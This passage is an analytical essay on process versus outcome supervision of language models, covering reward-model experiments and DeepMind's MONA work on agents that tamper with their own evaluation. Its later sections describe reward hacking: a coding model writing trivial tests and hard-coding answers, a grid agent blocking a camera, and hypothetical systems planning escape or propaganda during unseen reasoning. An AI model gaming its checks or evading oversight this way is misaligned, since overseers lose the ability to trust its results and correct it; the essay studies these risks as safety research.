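Lee and colleagues made the argument precise for a PRM that multiplies its step scores. They took the logarithm of the PRM's score, subtracted the logarithm of the true probability that the solution is correct, and proved that

average squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here T is the number of steps and σ² is the average variance of the error on a single step. Errors on two steps can be related only if the steps are at most k apart, and ρ limits how far such errors can cancel out. If σ² is 0.04 and nothing cancels, the bound is 0.16 for a four-step solution and 4 for a 100-step one. A typical error then changes the score by a factor of about 1.5 in the short solution and more than 7 in the long one.

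The matching result for ORMs is that their error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on length. But the proof assumes that the variation in an ORM's error has such a limit, which is much of what we would like to know. An ORM could easily fail to follow a 100-step argument that it has to judge as a whole.

The experiments support the argument better for generative PRMs than for discriminative ones. Both kinds became considerably worse than the ORMs at judging longer MMLU-Pro solutions. But only the generative PRM clearly helped less in subjects with longer solutions, with a correlation of −0.61. For the discriminative PRM the correlation was −0.06, which is practically zero, and with only 14 categories anything weaker than about 0.53 could easily be chance.

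Length also can't explain much when solutions are short. VersaPRM's training solutions averaged about six labelled steps. A PRM with a 2% false-alarm rate on each step would pass 89% of sound six-step solutions. Accumulated error should matter far more for reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which can write hundreds of steps for one problem.

### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Long solutions create another difficulty, because a model may make a mistake and then correct it. Suppose a patient weighs 70 kilograms and needs 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. A model writes that the dose is 300 milligrams, then checks the multiplication and changes the dose to 350. A PRM might give the wrong multiplication a score of 0.10 and the other three steps 0.95 each. If the solution's score is the lowest of its step scores, it gets 0.10 even though its final answer is correct.

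OpenAI's labellers stopped at the first bad step in a solution, and so did the Llama model that labelled solutions for VersaPRM. The training data therefore contains almost no examples of a successful recovery, and PRMs have little opportunity to learn to recognise one.

To measure the problem, Lee and colleagues used ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems in which experts had marked the mistakes. In 15.3% of the solutions, the final answer is right despite at least one wrong step. The PRMs were particularly bad at recognising that these answers were right. Increasing the model size from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters helped the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because the larger PRMs had learned more thoroughly to treat any solution with a mistake as wrong from that point on.

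This may not be a failure, because the test counts a PRM as wrong whenever it rejects a solution with a right answer, even if the reasoning deserved to be rejected. The 15.3% are the same solutions that ProcessBench had counted as evidence against rewarding final answers alone. Some of them do recover from a mistake, but others reach the right answer by luck or by an invalid method, and the test doesn't separate the two.

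Whether the PRM or the ORM did better therefore depends on what the overseer wants. A student who needs the right option should prefer the ORM. A hospital checking whether a system reasons soundly would want the PRM to reject the lucky guesses, but would need a version that can tell a corrected mistake from an uncorrected one.

When the researchers replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and left the final step alone, the ORMs did much worse at confirming the right answers, so they must have been using the steps rather than approving everything. However, recognising that a step belongs to a different solution is much easier than noticing that a relevant step is subtly wrong.

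### Human labels and machine labels

The other reason Lee and colleagues give is that step labels outside mathematics are noisy, which is also the main weakness of their comparison. People labelled the steps in mathematics, but a Llama model labelled them in the other subjects. The PRM may therefore have lost its advantage either because law is different from mathematics or because its labels were worse.

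The team randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K and trained new reward models on the result to test how much bad labels matter. The discriminative PRM was very sensitive to the flipped labels, so noisy labels could well be why it lost its lead. But random flips are rather artificial mistakes. A Llama model that gets a rule of evidence wrong will mislabel every solution that uses the rule, and a PRM trained on those labels will learn the same error.

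It is also unclear how much worse the machine labels were. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand. They agreed with the Llama model's labels on 83% of the solutions marked sound and 70% of those marked flawed, which suggests that about 75% of the dataset's labels are correct. They put the figure for PRM800K at around 80%, citing an online discussion among its users. With only 90 solutions checked, the 75% estimate could be off by nine points in either direction, so the two datasets may be equally accurate or differ widely.

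Another result favours the noisy-label explanation. Lee and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, relabel the MMLU-Pro training solutions, which replaced about 60% of the step labels. The discriminative PRM's score on Llama-3.1-8B solutions then rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, about 1.2 points above the ORM's 65.4%. This was a single test, and a routine technical adjustment, doubling the size of the PRM's trainable add-on, raised its score by about half a point. Still, the result suggests that the tie in the main experiment may not be permanent.

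The generative PRM had a separate problem because filtering removed most of the long solutions from its training data. The PRM learned from critiques by QwQ-32B, and the researchers kept a critique only if it agreed with the labels on every step up to the first mistake. If a critic agrees with the labels on 90% of steps, all its judgments will match for 59% of five-step solutions but only 12% of 20-step ones.

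Only 28.0% of the generative PRM's critiques passed the filter, against 51.1% for the generative ORM, whose critiques had to agree only on the final answer. In engineering the figures were 13.5% and 37.0%. The generative PRM therefore trained on about half as much data, with an unrepresentative share of short solutions, and it helped least in the subjects where the filter most distorted solution lengths. Loosening the filter let 45.5% through but raised the PRM's score by only about 0.6 points, so the filter can't be the whole explanation.

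The ORM's labels also changed between the two settings. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if the human labellers had approved every step, instead of using the answer key. These labels resemble the whole-solution verdicts that OpenAI obtained from its large PRM. In the other subjects, they used the key, so the ORM was trained on exactly what the test would measure, while the PRM was trained on labels that a Llama model gave each step.

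A cleaner experiment would have lawyers and doctors label the steps of a few thousand solutions, and would use the same machine labeling for mathematics as for law. Until someone does this, the comparison is best read as showing that the step labels developers can get cheaply outside mathematics are no better than an answer key at picking out right answers.

### Exact labels from planning and logic

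Two projects from 2026 avoid noisy labels by using problems where a program can work out the value of each step. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, used classical planning puzzles, such as carrying cars across a river by ferry or moving the discs in the Tower of Hanoi. In these puzzles, a step is an action, and planning software can calculate whether it is possible and whether it brings the goal closer. They gave each action one of five rewards:

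| Action | Reward |
|---|---|
| Breaks the rules, such as loading a car when the ferry is on the other bank | 0 |
| Makes the goal impossible to reach | 0.25 |
| Has to be undone later | 0.5 |
| Is valid but belongs to no shortest plan | 0.75 |
| Belongs to a shortest plan | 1 |

This produced nearly a million labelled steps from about 15,000 puzzles. Pisano and Navigli translated the steps into plain English, added them to existing mathematical training data, and tested whether PRMs trained on the combined data could find the first mistake in solutions from several subjects. A score of 100 would mean finding the first mistake in every flawed solution and never reporting a mistake in a correct one.

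For a PRM based on Llama and trained on PRM800K, adding the planning data, which included puzzles about ferries, raised the score for spotting mistakes in reasoning from 24.0 to 35.5 in medicine and from 25.0 to 36.6 in biology. The improvement in mathematics was smaller, from 39.3 to 44.4. The researchers also read 100 examples from several benchmarks and models, and found that PRMs trained with the planning data were better at noticing unjustified assumptions and badly framed problems, perhaps because every planning step depends on conditions that have to hold first.

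Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, used a similar method with formal logic. They generated a correct chain of deductions, inserted an error at a chosen step and used a logic program to recalculate everything after it. This makes the location of the first error certain, and the rest of the argument follows logically from it, as it does when people make mistakes.

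A Llama-based PRM trained on these examples chose the right solution to logic problems from eight options 59.1% of the time on average, compared with 52.8% for the untrained model and 57.5% for the best alternative trained on other step data. It transferred poorly to mathematics, where its score for finding mistakes rose from 4.1 to only 19.2 out of 100. Chi and Wang say their method best suits fields with a fairly explicit logical form.

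These results count against the view that step labels work only in mathematics. They also make it more plausible that poor labels held back the PRMs on MMLU-Pro. But like the VersaPRM study, neither project trained an ORM on the same problems. Both compared PRMs with other PRMs or untrained models. No planner can decide whether a doctor should have ordered another test, and the score in medicine is still low, at 36 out of 100.

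### What an exam leaves out

VersaPRM's step labels concerned the reasoning, but they depended on the answer key. Zeng and colleagues gave the Llama model that labeled the steps the correct option and detailed definitions of good and bad steps, and told it to treat any step that contradicted the correct option as bad. On the solutions the model had first called sound, its agreement with their own judgment fell from 83% to 7% when they removed both the key and the definitions. Because they removed both at once, this comparison can't show how much of the drop was due to the key.

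That result suggests that machine step labels may be unreliable where no answer key exists. OpenAI's human labellers also saw the final answers, but they were checking competition mathematics, much of which they could have solved themselves. A model that labels legal reasoning without knowing the answer may have no reliable way to tell which step is wrong.

The definitions include legibility. Zeng and colleagues instructed the Llama model to mark a step as bad if confirming it would take a lot of effort, even if the step might be correct. This discourages a PRM from approving steps that readers can't follow, and does so more directly than the step labels in PRM800K. Zeng and colleagues didn't test whether the solutions that VersaPRM scored higher were easier for people to check.

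Multiple choice also makes correct guesses common. Suppose a model knows the answers to 30% of the law questions and guesses the rest at random. With ten options per question, it gets another 7% of the questions right by chance, for a total of 37%, close to the majority vote's actual score. Almost a fifth of its correct answers are then guesses. It would guess right more often if it first ruled out a few wrong options, perhaps for bad reasons. A model rarely guesses the right answer to a mathematics problem when it has to produce a number without options to choose from.

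Outcome labels are probably weaker evidence of good reasoning in law than in school mathematics. This does little harm when training a reward model to pick the right option, because the answer key correctly identifies that option. But it matters for the claim that process supervision produces correct steps. An experiment that measured trace error might find a larger advantage for step labels than one that counted right options, as Lee and colleagues' did.

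The work of a lawyer or doctor differs from an exam in a more basic way, because an exam supplies the question and ten possible answers. A lawyer has to find out which facts matter, decide what to look up and write advice whose quality may become clear only years later, or never. Stuhlmüller and Byun proposed supervising the process for tasks of this kind, where nobody can observe the outcome in time.

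### How skill transfers to tasks without a key

If mathematics benchmarks predicted success on open-ended tasks, the lack of an answer key for those tasks would matter less, because developers could choose a training method on mathematics and trust the results to carry over. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far results carry over. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 prompts each with the same learning algorithm, varying only the prompts and the reward.

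The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions on many subjects collected from the web, or ordinary chat requests. For the first two kinds, the reward could come either from checking the final answer or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and never given a correct answer. Chat requests have no correct answer, so their reward could come only from the reward model.

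The researchers then tested each copy on MATH, HumanEval (a set of short programming tasks) and AlpacaEval, in which another AI model compares two replies to an open-ended request. The AlpacaEval figures are the share of comparisons each copy won, adjusted for the length of its replies.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
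| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web questions | Answer check | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web questions | Preference model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat requests | Preference model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on chat requests improved performance in mathematics about as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved chat only about half as much as training on chat did. More data with checkable answers didn't seem to help. Another group trained a similar model on 46 times as many web questions, also with checked answers, and it won only 30.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons.

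In the MATH column, the five trained models are within 2.2 points of one another, so a researcher who tested them only on MATH would conclude that the choice of prompts and reward hardly mattered. But on open-ended requests, the best of them wins twice as often as the worst. If the choice between process and outcome supervision has effects of this kind, testing on MATH could miss them too.

The AlpacaEval column may be biased because an AI judge picked the winners, and it may favor the same traits as the preference model that supplied the rewards, including agreeableness or confidence. On another benchmark, the chat-trained model still scored higher after an adjustment for length and formatting, with 77.0% against 62.8% for the model trained on checked mathematics. That adjustment addresses bias toward long and heavily formatted replies, but not toward flattery.

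The experiment rewarded only complete responses. It therefore tested two kinds of outcome feedback, a checked answer and an overall opinion, and doesn't show whether opinions about individual steps would transfer better.

### Grading real work by hand

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has tried to measure open-ended work more directly by giving AI models its own staff's work to do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October 2026, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Like the staff, the models had to gather background information and use software, and Epoch judged their results by the same standards.

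Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of those standards. They give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness, including that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade. This fairly describes how GSM8K and MATH came to dominate research on process supervision.

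Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard. Those two have the highest scores on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks, so leading on those benchmarks was not enough to do Epoch's work as well as its staff.

A low grade for a finished research article doesn't show where the work went wrong. An overseer watching the work could tell a model to try a second approach before it writes anything. Feedback on steps might therefore be useful in research, but Epoch evaluated finished models and didn't train them.

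Hong and colleagues point out that evaluating models on such tasks also takes more work than running most standard benchmarks. A developer who wanted to use the grades as rewards would need many more of them, and might have another model do the grading to save time. There would be no answer key to correct that model's grades, and machine labels were a problem on law exams even with one.

### Rewards from a rubric

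Epoch graded the work against a rubric, a list of things that a good piece of work should do. A developer can turn such a list into a reward by adding up the points a response earns:

reward = points earned ÷ points available

Rubrics are attractive for open-ended tasks because they replace one vague question about quality with several narrower ones. Whether a rubric is a form of process supervision depends on what its items describe. "The memo discusses the leading case against the client" describes the finished memo, while "The model looked for cases against the client before it chose a position" describes how the model produced it, and a grader needs a record of that work to check it.

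The rule for combining the items matters as much as the items. Suppose a legal memo can earn three points for finding the right statute, three for discussing contrary cases, three for applying the law to the facts and one for clear writing. A memo based on a repealed statute might still score 70%, though it would be worse for the client than no memo. Using the lowest item score instead of the sum would give that memo 0, but would also give 0 to a memo whose only fault was bad writing.

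PRMs have the same difficulty, since their step scores also need combining. Lee and colleagues tried several rules in the MMLU-Pro experiment. Taking the lowest step score beat taking the average for all five sets of solutions, by 0.3 to 2.5 points. One very bad step was a better sign of a wrong answer than a mediocre average. That may not hold for a long research project, where a failed early experiment is a normal part of good work.

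The 2025 paper on miracle steps proposed rubric rewards as a remedy for spurious solutions, but tested them on mathematics, where an answer key could show whether they helped. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Epoch compared feedback on steps with feedback on results, and the legal and medical exams that Lee and colleagues used have answer keys. None of these studies tests process supervision on the kind of work Ought recommended it for.

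A fair test would be expensive but straightforward to design. Researchers could train two copies of a model to write legal memos, one using lawyers' marks on the steps of the research and the other using a second group's marks on only the finished memos. Both groups of lawyers would need the same amount of time, because without an answer key the second group would also have to read the work closely to judge it. Other lawyers would then grade new memos from both copies without knowing which copy wrote each one, and check the sources for mistakes that a quick reader would miss.

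## Agents that can influence their own evaluation

A model's output cannot change the answer key on GSM8K, MATH or a law exam. An agent that edits files, runs programs and sends messages may write part of the evidence that people later use to judge its work, or change what a sensor records. The claim that process supervision removes the incentive to tamper with evaluation is about such agents, so researchers can test it only where tampering is possible.

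Uesato and colleagues argued in 2022 that if people rate each action by itself, an action's later effects cannot raise its reward. For this to hold, training must also not credit an early step with rewards that arrive later, and a developer can easily collect step labels without meeting that condition. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much this condition matters by building small environments in which an agent could interfere with its own evaluation.

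### How MONA works

Reinforcement learning ordinarily trains an agent to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected rewards from all later steps

The second term allows an agent to learn to sacrifice a chess piece for a later win. It also allows an agent to learn to disable a sensor. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces that term with a forecast:

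reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps that would not have earned it separately. Farquhar and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to control something if its action can affect that thing and, through it, a reward that training counts. They proved that these incentives cover every later situation and reward under ordinary reinforcement learning, but only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval under MONA.

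The proof is short because it only follows the arrows in a diagram from an action to the rewards that count. It also shows that under MONA, an agent still gains by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

### Writing the tests and then the program

The first environment imitates a developer who cannot check a program properly and relies on the model for help. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, read a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program, and its reward depended mainly on how many of its own tests the program passed. Another copy of Gemini graded the tests for validity and correctness, but it was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The team trained the model on 649 problems and kept another 500 for evaluation. Every problem also had a thorough set of tests that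 did not affect the reward.

The grade for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose that thorough tests get a grade of 1 and the model's program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests get 0.9 and a careless program passes them all. Leaving out a penalty for long programs, the rewards are:

| Tests | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
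| Trivial | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the totals to adjust how the model writes tests, so it reinforces trivial tests. MONA compares only 0.10 with 0.09, so it reinforces thorough tests.

The result held across ten training runs of each kind. The ordinarily trained model earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs were worse and did badly on the thorough tests. Both models received the same kinds of feedback, and both tried the hack at some point during training.

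The hack developed gradually. One problem asked for a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinarily trained model was testing only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences. By about step 500, when asked for a program that sorts a list of numbers, the ordinarily trained model wrote one that returned the list unchanged. Its ten tests were identical and used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted.

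The alignment tax in this environment was positive when measured by the reward that the developer could see, because MONA scored lower than ordinary training, but negative when measured by the thorough tests, where MONA scored higher. This difference cannot appear on a mathematics benchmark, because the answer key provides both the outcome reward and the final measure of success.

The result depended on the grader more than the instructions suggest. A trivial test can be as correct as a thorough one, so a grader that rewarded only correctness would give a MONA model no reason to prefer thorough tests. When Filan (2025) raised this in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, a co-author of the paper, replied that the grading model probably also favoured more comprehensive tests, and that the team had not tried rewarding correctness alone. He expected that the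 model would keep whatever habits it started with under such a reward.

Lindner reasonably defended the imperfect grader as realistic, because a person would also find ten identical tests odd without working out what they were for. MONA therefore needs an overseer who rates the first step of a hack slightly lower than honest work, but the overseer does not have to recognise the hack.

### A camera that the agent can block

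The second environment is a 4 × 4 grid with a hole in the bottom left corner and two boxes. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent gets 1 point for every box in the hole and loses 0.01 for every step it takes, up to a limit of 50. A camera at the right end of the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent can therefore earn a second point by blocking the camera with one box, pushing the other into the hole, and then pushing in the first.

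The designers' intended score gives 1 point for the first box and takes 1 away for the second. Suppose the honest solution takes 5 steps and the hack takes 15.

| Behaviour | Reward the agent gets | Intended score |
|---|---|---|
| One box in 5 steps | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 |
| Camera blocked, two boxes in 15 steps | 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 | 1 − 1 − 0.15 = −0.15 |

The reward for a second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts only 50 steps, so the hack increases the agent's total reward whenever the agent has time to finish it.

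For MONA, the team calculated the approval from the intended score that a well-behaved agent could still get from the new position. A first step towards the honest solution costs 0.01 and leaves four steps to go:

−0.01 + (1 − 0.04) = 0.95

If a first step towards blocking the camera would leave an honest agent with six steps to go, its value is

−0.01 + (1 − 0.06) = 0.93

The MONA agent takes the honest step, because the 1.85 points at the end of the other route do not enter the comparison.

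The same arithmetic shows a gap in the protection. If the agent found the camera already blocked, with one box in the hole and the other a single push away, it would push the second box in, because the extra point would be an immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a short-sighted agent can exploit a hack it has set up by accident, but they think this is much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

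*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the data DeepMind released for one version of this experiment, the ordinarily trained agent hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. DeepMind's team also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera. That agent stopped blocking it and learned the intended behaviour about as fast as an agent trained from scratch, so MONA did more than keep the agent from discovering the hack.

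The team also tried intermediate horizons, letting the agent count rewards a set number of steps ahead. A longer horizon helped the agent complete the task when the approval was unreliable, but it also made hacking more likely. In a version where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe. To choose a safe horizon, a developer would have to guess how many steps the easiest hack takes.

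With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval. Safety in this environment came mainly from the short horizon, and the approval made the agent competent.

A third environment, in which a model reviewed simulated loan applications, also produced reward hacking under ordinary training but not under MONA.

### Step rewards are not enough

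The ordinarily trained models in these experiments did not receive pure outcome supervision. In the coding task, a grader scored the tests directly, which is feedback on an intermediate step, and the model still learned to hack. According to Farquhar and colleagues, adding step-level rewards to ordinary reinforcement learning encourages an agent to follow a process that looks good and also leads to a high final reward. An undetected hack meets both conditions, so step-level rewards alone did not remove the incentive to tamper.

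Limiting the horizon is not enough either if the step scores depend on results. In the loan environment, the team had a frozen copy of the model complete the task after the first step, and used the reward it earned as the approval. Training still counted only one step at a time, but hacking returned, as the trained model learned to take first steps that led the frozen copy to a high reward by an unintended route.

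Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise overseers to judge whether a plan seems good, without checking how it turns out. In the safest form of approval they rank, the overseer judges whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but this rules out anything the overseer could not do. Overseers can allow more if they judge how useful the action looks assuming the agent will continue. They could also consult a prediction market, but that is riskier. In the coding task, a trader who noticed that trivial tests lead to high scores would bet on those tests without mentioning that nobody wants them. The least safe option in the ranking is to wait for the real result and reward the action accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

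This advice excludes the common substitute for human step labels in mathematics, in which a model finishes a solution many times from a given step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, used eight completions per step. A "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. A "hard" label is 1 if any completion does, and the team used hard labels for training. If a model recovers from a certain bad step only 10% of the time, the chance that the step still gets a hard label of 1 is

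1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

Despite this noise, the labels improved performance. Reinforcement learning with a reward for each step raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while training with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

In mathematics these labels cannot encourage tampering, because none of the completions can change the answer key. In the coding task they can. If a model completed the task eight times after writing trivial tests, all eight programs might pass, compared with perhaps five of eight after thorough tests. The soft labels would then be 1 for the trivial tests and 0.625 for the thorough ones. A PRM trained on them would score the hack higher, at the very step where a human grader might have objected. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a post about their paper, exclude process rewards that are "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

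DeepMind's 2022 experiment on GSM8K used a form of short-sighted training. In one version, the model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the process reward model scored highest, and continued from there. It then learned to imitate the solutions built this way. Uesato and colleagues describe this as treating "each step as an individual episode", so later scores did not affect which step was chosen.

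The PRM's human labels also fit MONA's requirements fairly well, although the PRM started out as an ORM and the team used final-answer error to pick the best of five training rounds. The resulting model had a final-answer error of 12.9% and a trace error of 3.8%, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% for a version trained on whole solutions that an ORM scored highest. Short-sighted training therefore barely increased errors on GSM8K, but the benchmark doesn't contain the risks that such training is meant to prevent.

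| Source of step scores | Later rewards count | Only the current step counts |
|---|---|---|
| An overseer's judgment | Ordinary training on the coding task: hacking | MONA on the coding task: no multi-step hacking. DeepMind's 2022 training: no way to tamper |
| The results of completing the task | Ordinary reinforcement learning with Math-Shepherd's labels: no way to tamper | Short-sighted training with simulated outcomes: hacking |

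### Hacks within a single step

Even with human judgment and a short horizon, an agent can cheat within one step. In the coding task, a model could write a program that recognised each of its ten tests and returned the stored answer. Models sometimes did this, more often under ordinary training than under MONA. The team discouraged it by deducting 0.002 points per character of the program. If each of ten special cases takes 40 characters, the penalty is 0.8 points, most of what the program could earn. The ordinarily trained model got around this penalty by repeating the same test, because a program needs only one stored answer to pass ten identical tests.

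Flattery can also fit into a single reply. The chatbots that learned from simulated users to encourage drug use needed only one message to earn a good rating, so a shorter horizon would not have helped. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. They argue that hacks within such a step are usually easier to detect and do less damage. They call this argument pragmatic and offer no guarantee.

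In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a deeper objection to short-sighted training, which Filan put to Lindner. An overseer has to imagine where an action leads before approving it, and an agent may learn to exploit this imagined future instead of the real one. In Ngo's example, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, fails to see that it would be propaganda for AI, and approves the paragraph because the book would sell well. Training then rewards the first step of a harmful plan, even though the reward doesn't depend on any later step. MONA protects against plans whose early steps look pointless or strange to the overseer, but the first step of this plan looks attractive.

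### How far the experiments go

The coding task has two steps and the grid has 16 squares. The team told its coding model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt lowered its starting performance to leave room for improvement. Farquhar and colleagues believe the prompt subtly affected what the model tried during training. They report that without it, ordinary training still produced the hack and MONA did not, but the MONA model learned nothing new. The prompt is therefore needed only for the evidence that MONA teaches useful skills while preventing the hack.

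In the forum discussion of *MONA*, one author said the team had tried more realistic settings but found it very hard to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at all. The core team had since moved on to other projects and hoped others would continue the work.

Heath studied the grid world in March 2026. The comparison between 91.5% and 0% comes from DeepMind's released data, so it confirms the published result but doesn't independently repeat the training. Heath's own contribution was to replace the perfect approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be intended behaviour or a hack, and the difference between the estimates served as the approval.

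The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in DeepMind's experiment, and most configurations had only one run. Longer training might have made the agent competent or brought the hacking back. It is therefore unclear whether MONA still works when the overseer is a trained model, as it would probably have to be for an agent that takes millions of actions.

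### Byrnes and Karnofsky on hidden thinking

Steven Byrnes examined the idea behind MONA in 2023, after a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One of MONA's authors later confirmed to Byrnes that the idea was the same.

Byrnes objected to the name "process-based", calling it "almost a shell game", because the steps an AI system prints look like a process, but each is also the outcome of thinking that nobody has seen. Suppose a system has to design a cheaper laser sensor for cars. It thinks for a while and prints a first step, such as listing the existing technical approaches, then thinks again and prints the next step. The system could spend that time planning its escape and then print whatever would help.

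Karnofsky's version did not depend on people seeing the thinking. The system could think for five hours in a way nobody understood and then propose sending an email, as long as it had no contact with the outside world during those hours and people judged the email before anyone sent it. Training would then adjust only the thinking since the previous step. The system could never learn from the real effects of its emails, so training could not gradually reinforce small, unnoticed grabs for money or influence. Byrnes agreed that this solved the problem it was meant to solve.

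They disagreed about how much of the danger remained. Byrnes also worried that a system might behave well throughout training and then suddenly act on its own goals. To write proposals that auditors like, a system has to plan, invent strategies and predict what the auditors will think. Its expectations about the future will often match the auditors', so training may reinforce a concern for long-term results even though it rewards only the next step. Byrnes concluded that developers would still need a way to shape a model's motivations directly, by working on its internals.

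Karnofsky accepted that such goals could arise but thought them noticeably less likely to cause trouble than training that rewards unintended outcomes. He thought there was a significant chance that work on models' internals would fail but the danger Byrnes described would not materialise. MONA's experiments cannot settle this, because they measured behaviour that training had rewarded. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that an agent might choose a step that commits its future self to its own goals, even though nothing in the training encourages this.

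### The cost of judging one step at a time

Byrnes predicted a very high alignment tax and thought that very capable systems trained with process supervision might achieve nothing significant. Suppose a system designing an aeroplane proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. An auditor might confirm that the question is sensible. But to train the system well, the auditor has to prefer this question to thousands of similar ones that would not help, and that may require knowing the design almost as well as the system does.

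Requests for information are also hard to evaluate. A system might propose spending $225 on a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the legal limits. The auditor can tell whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the system is. Training therefore rewards requests that sound useful, even if the system already has the information.

Byrnes and Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would miss some good strategies because an overseer could not see their value. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never find such moves. They consider this loss acceptable when nobody can tell a brilliant but incomprehensible strategy from a harmful one, but in January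 2025 they did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time.

Karnofsky expected the drawback to be smaller than Byrnes did. In the forum discussion, one of MONA's authors gave a reason for moderate optimism, using the example of an agent that books a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on the menu when the agent should have clicked on the booking page. After seeing the menu open, the overseer would approve going back and clicking on the right link. The agent would waste some steps but still get the table.

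That works because the mistake becomes obvious at once and is easy to undo, which is not true of many decisions in aeroplane design. The experiments do not test the harder case, because a grader can judge ten unit tests without knowing a project's history, and approval in the grid world came from a program that had calculated the best move from every position.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved that a MONA agent can earn at least as much reward as an expert if the approval correctly predicts how well the expert would do after each action. To make such predictions for a long engineering project, an overseer would need much of the knowledge that Byrnes expects auditors to lack.
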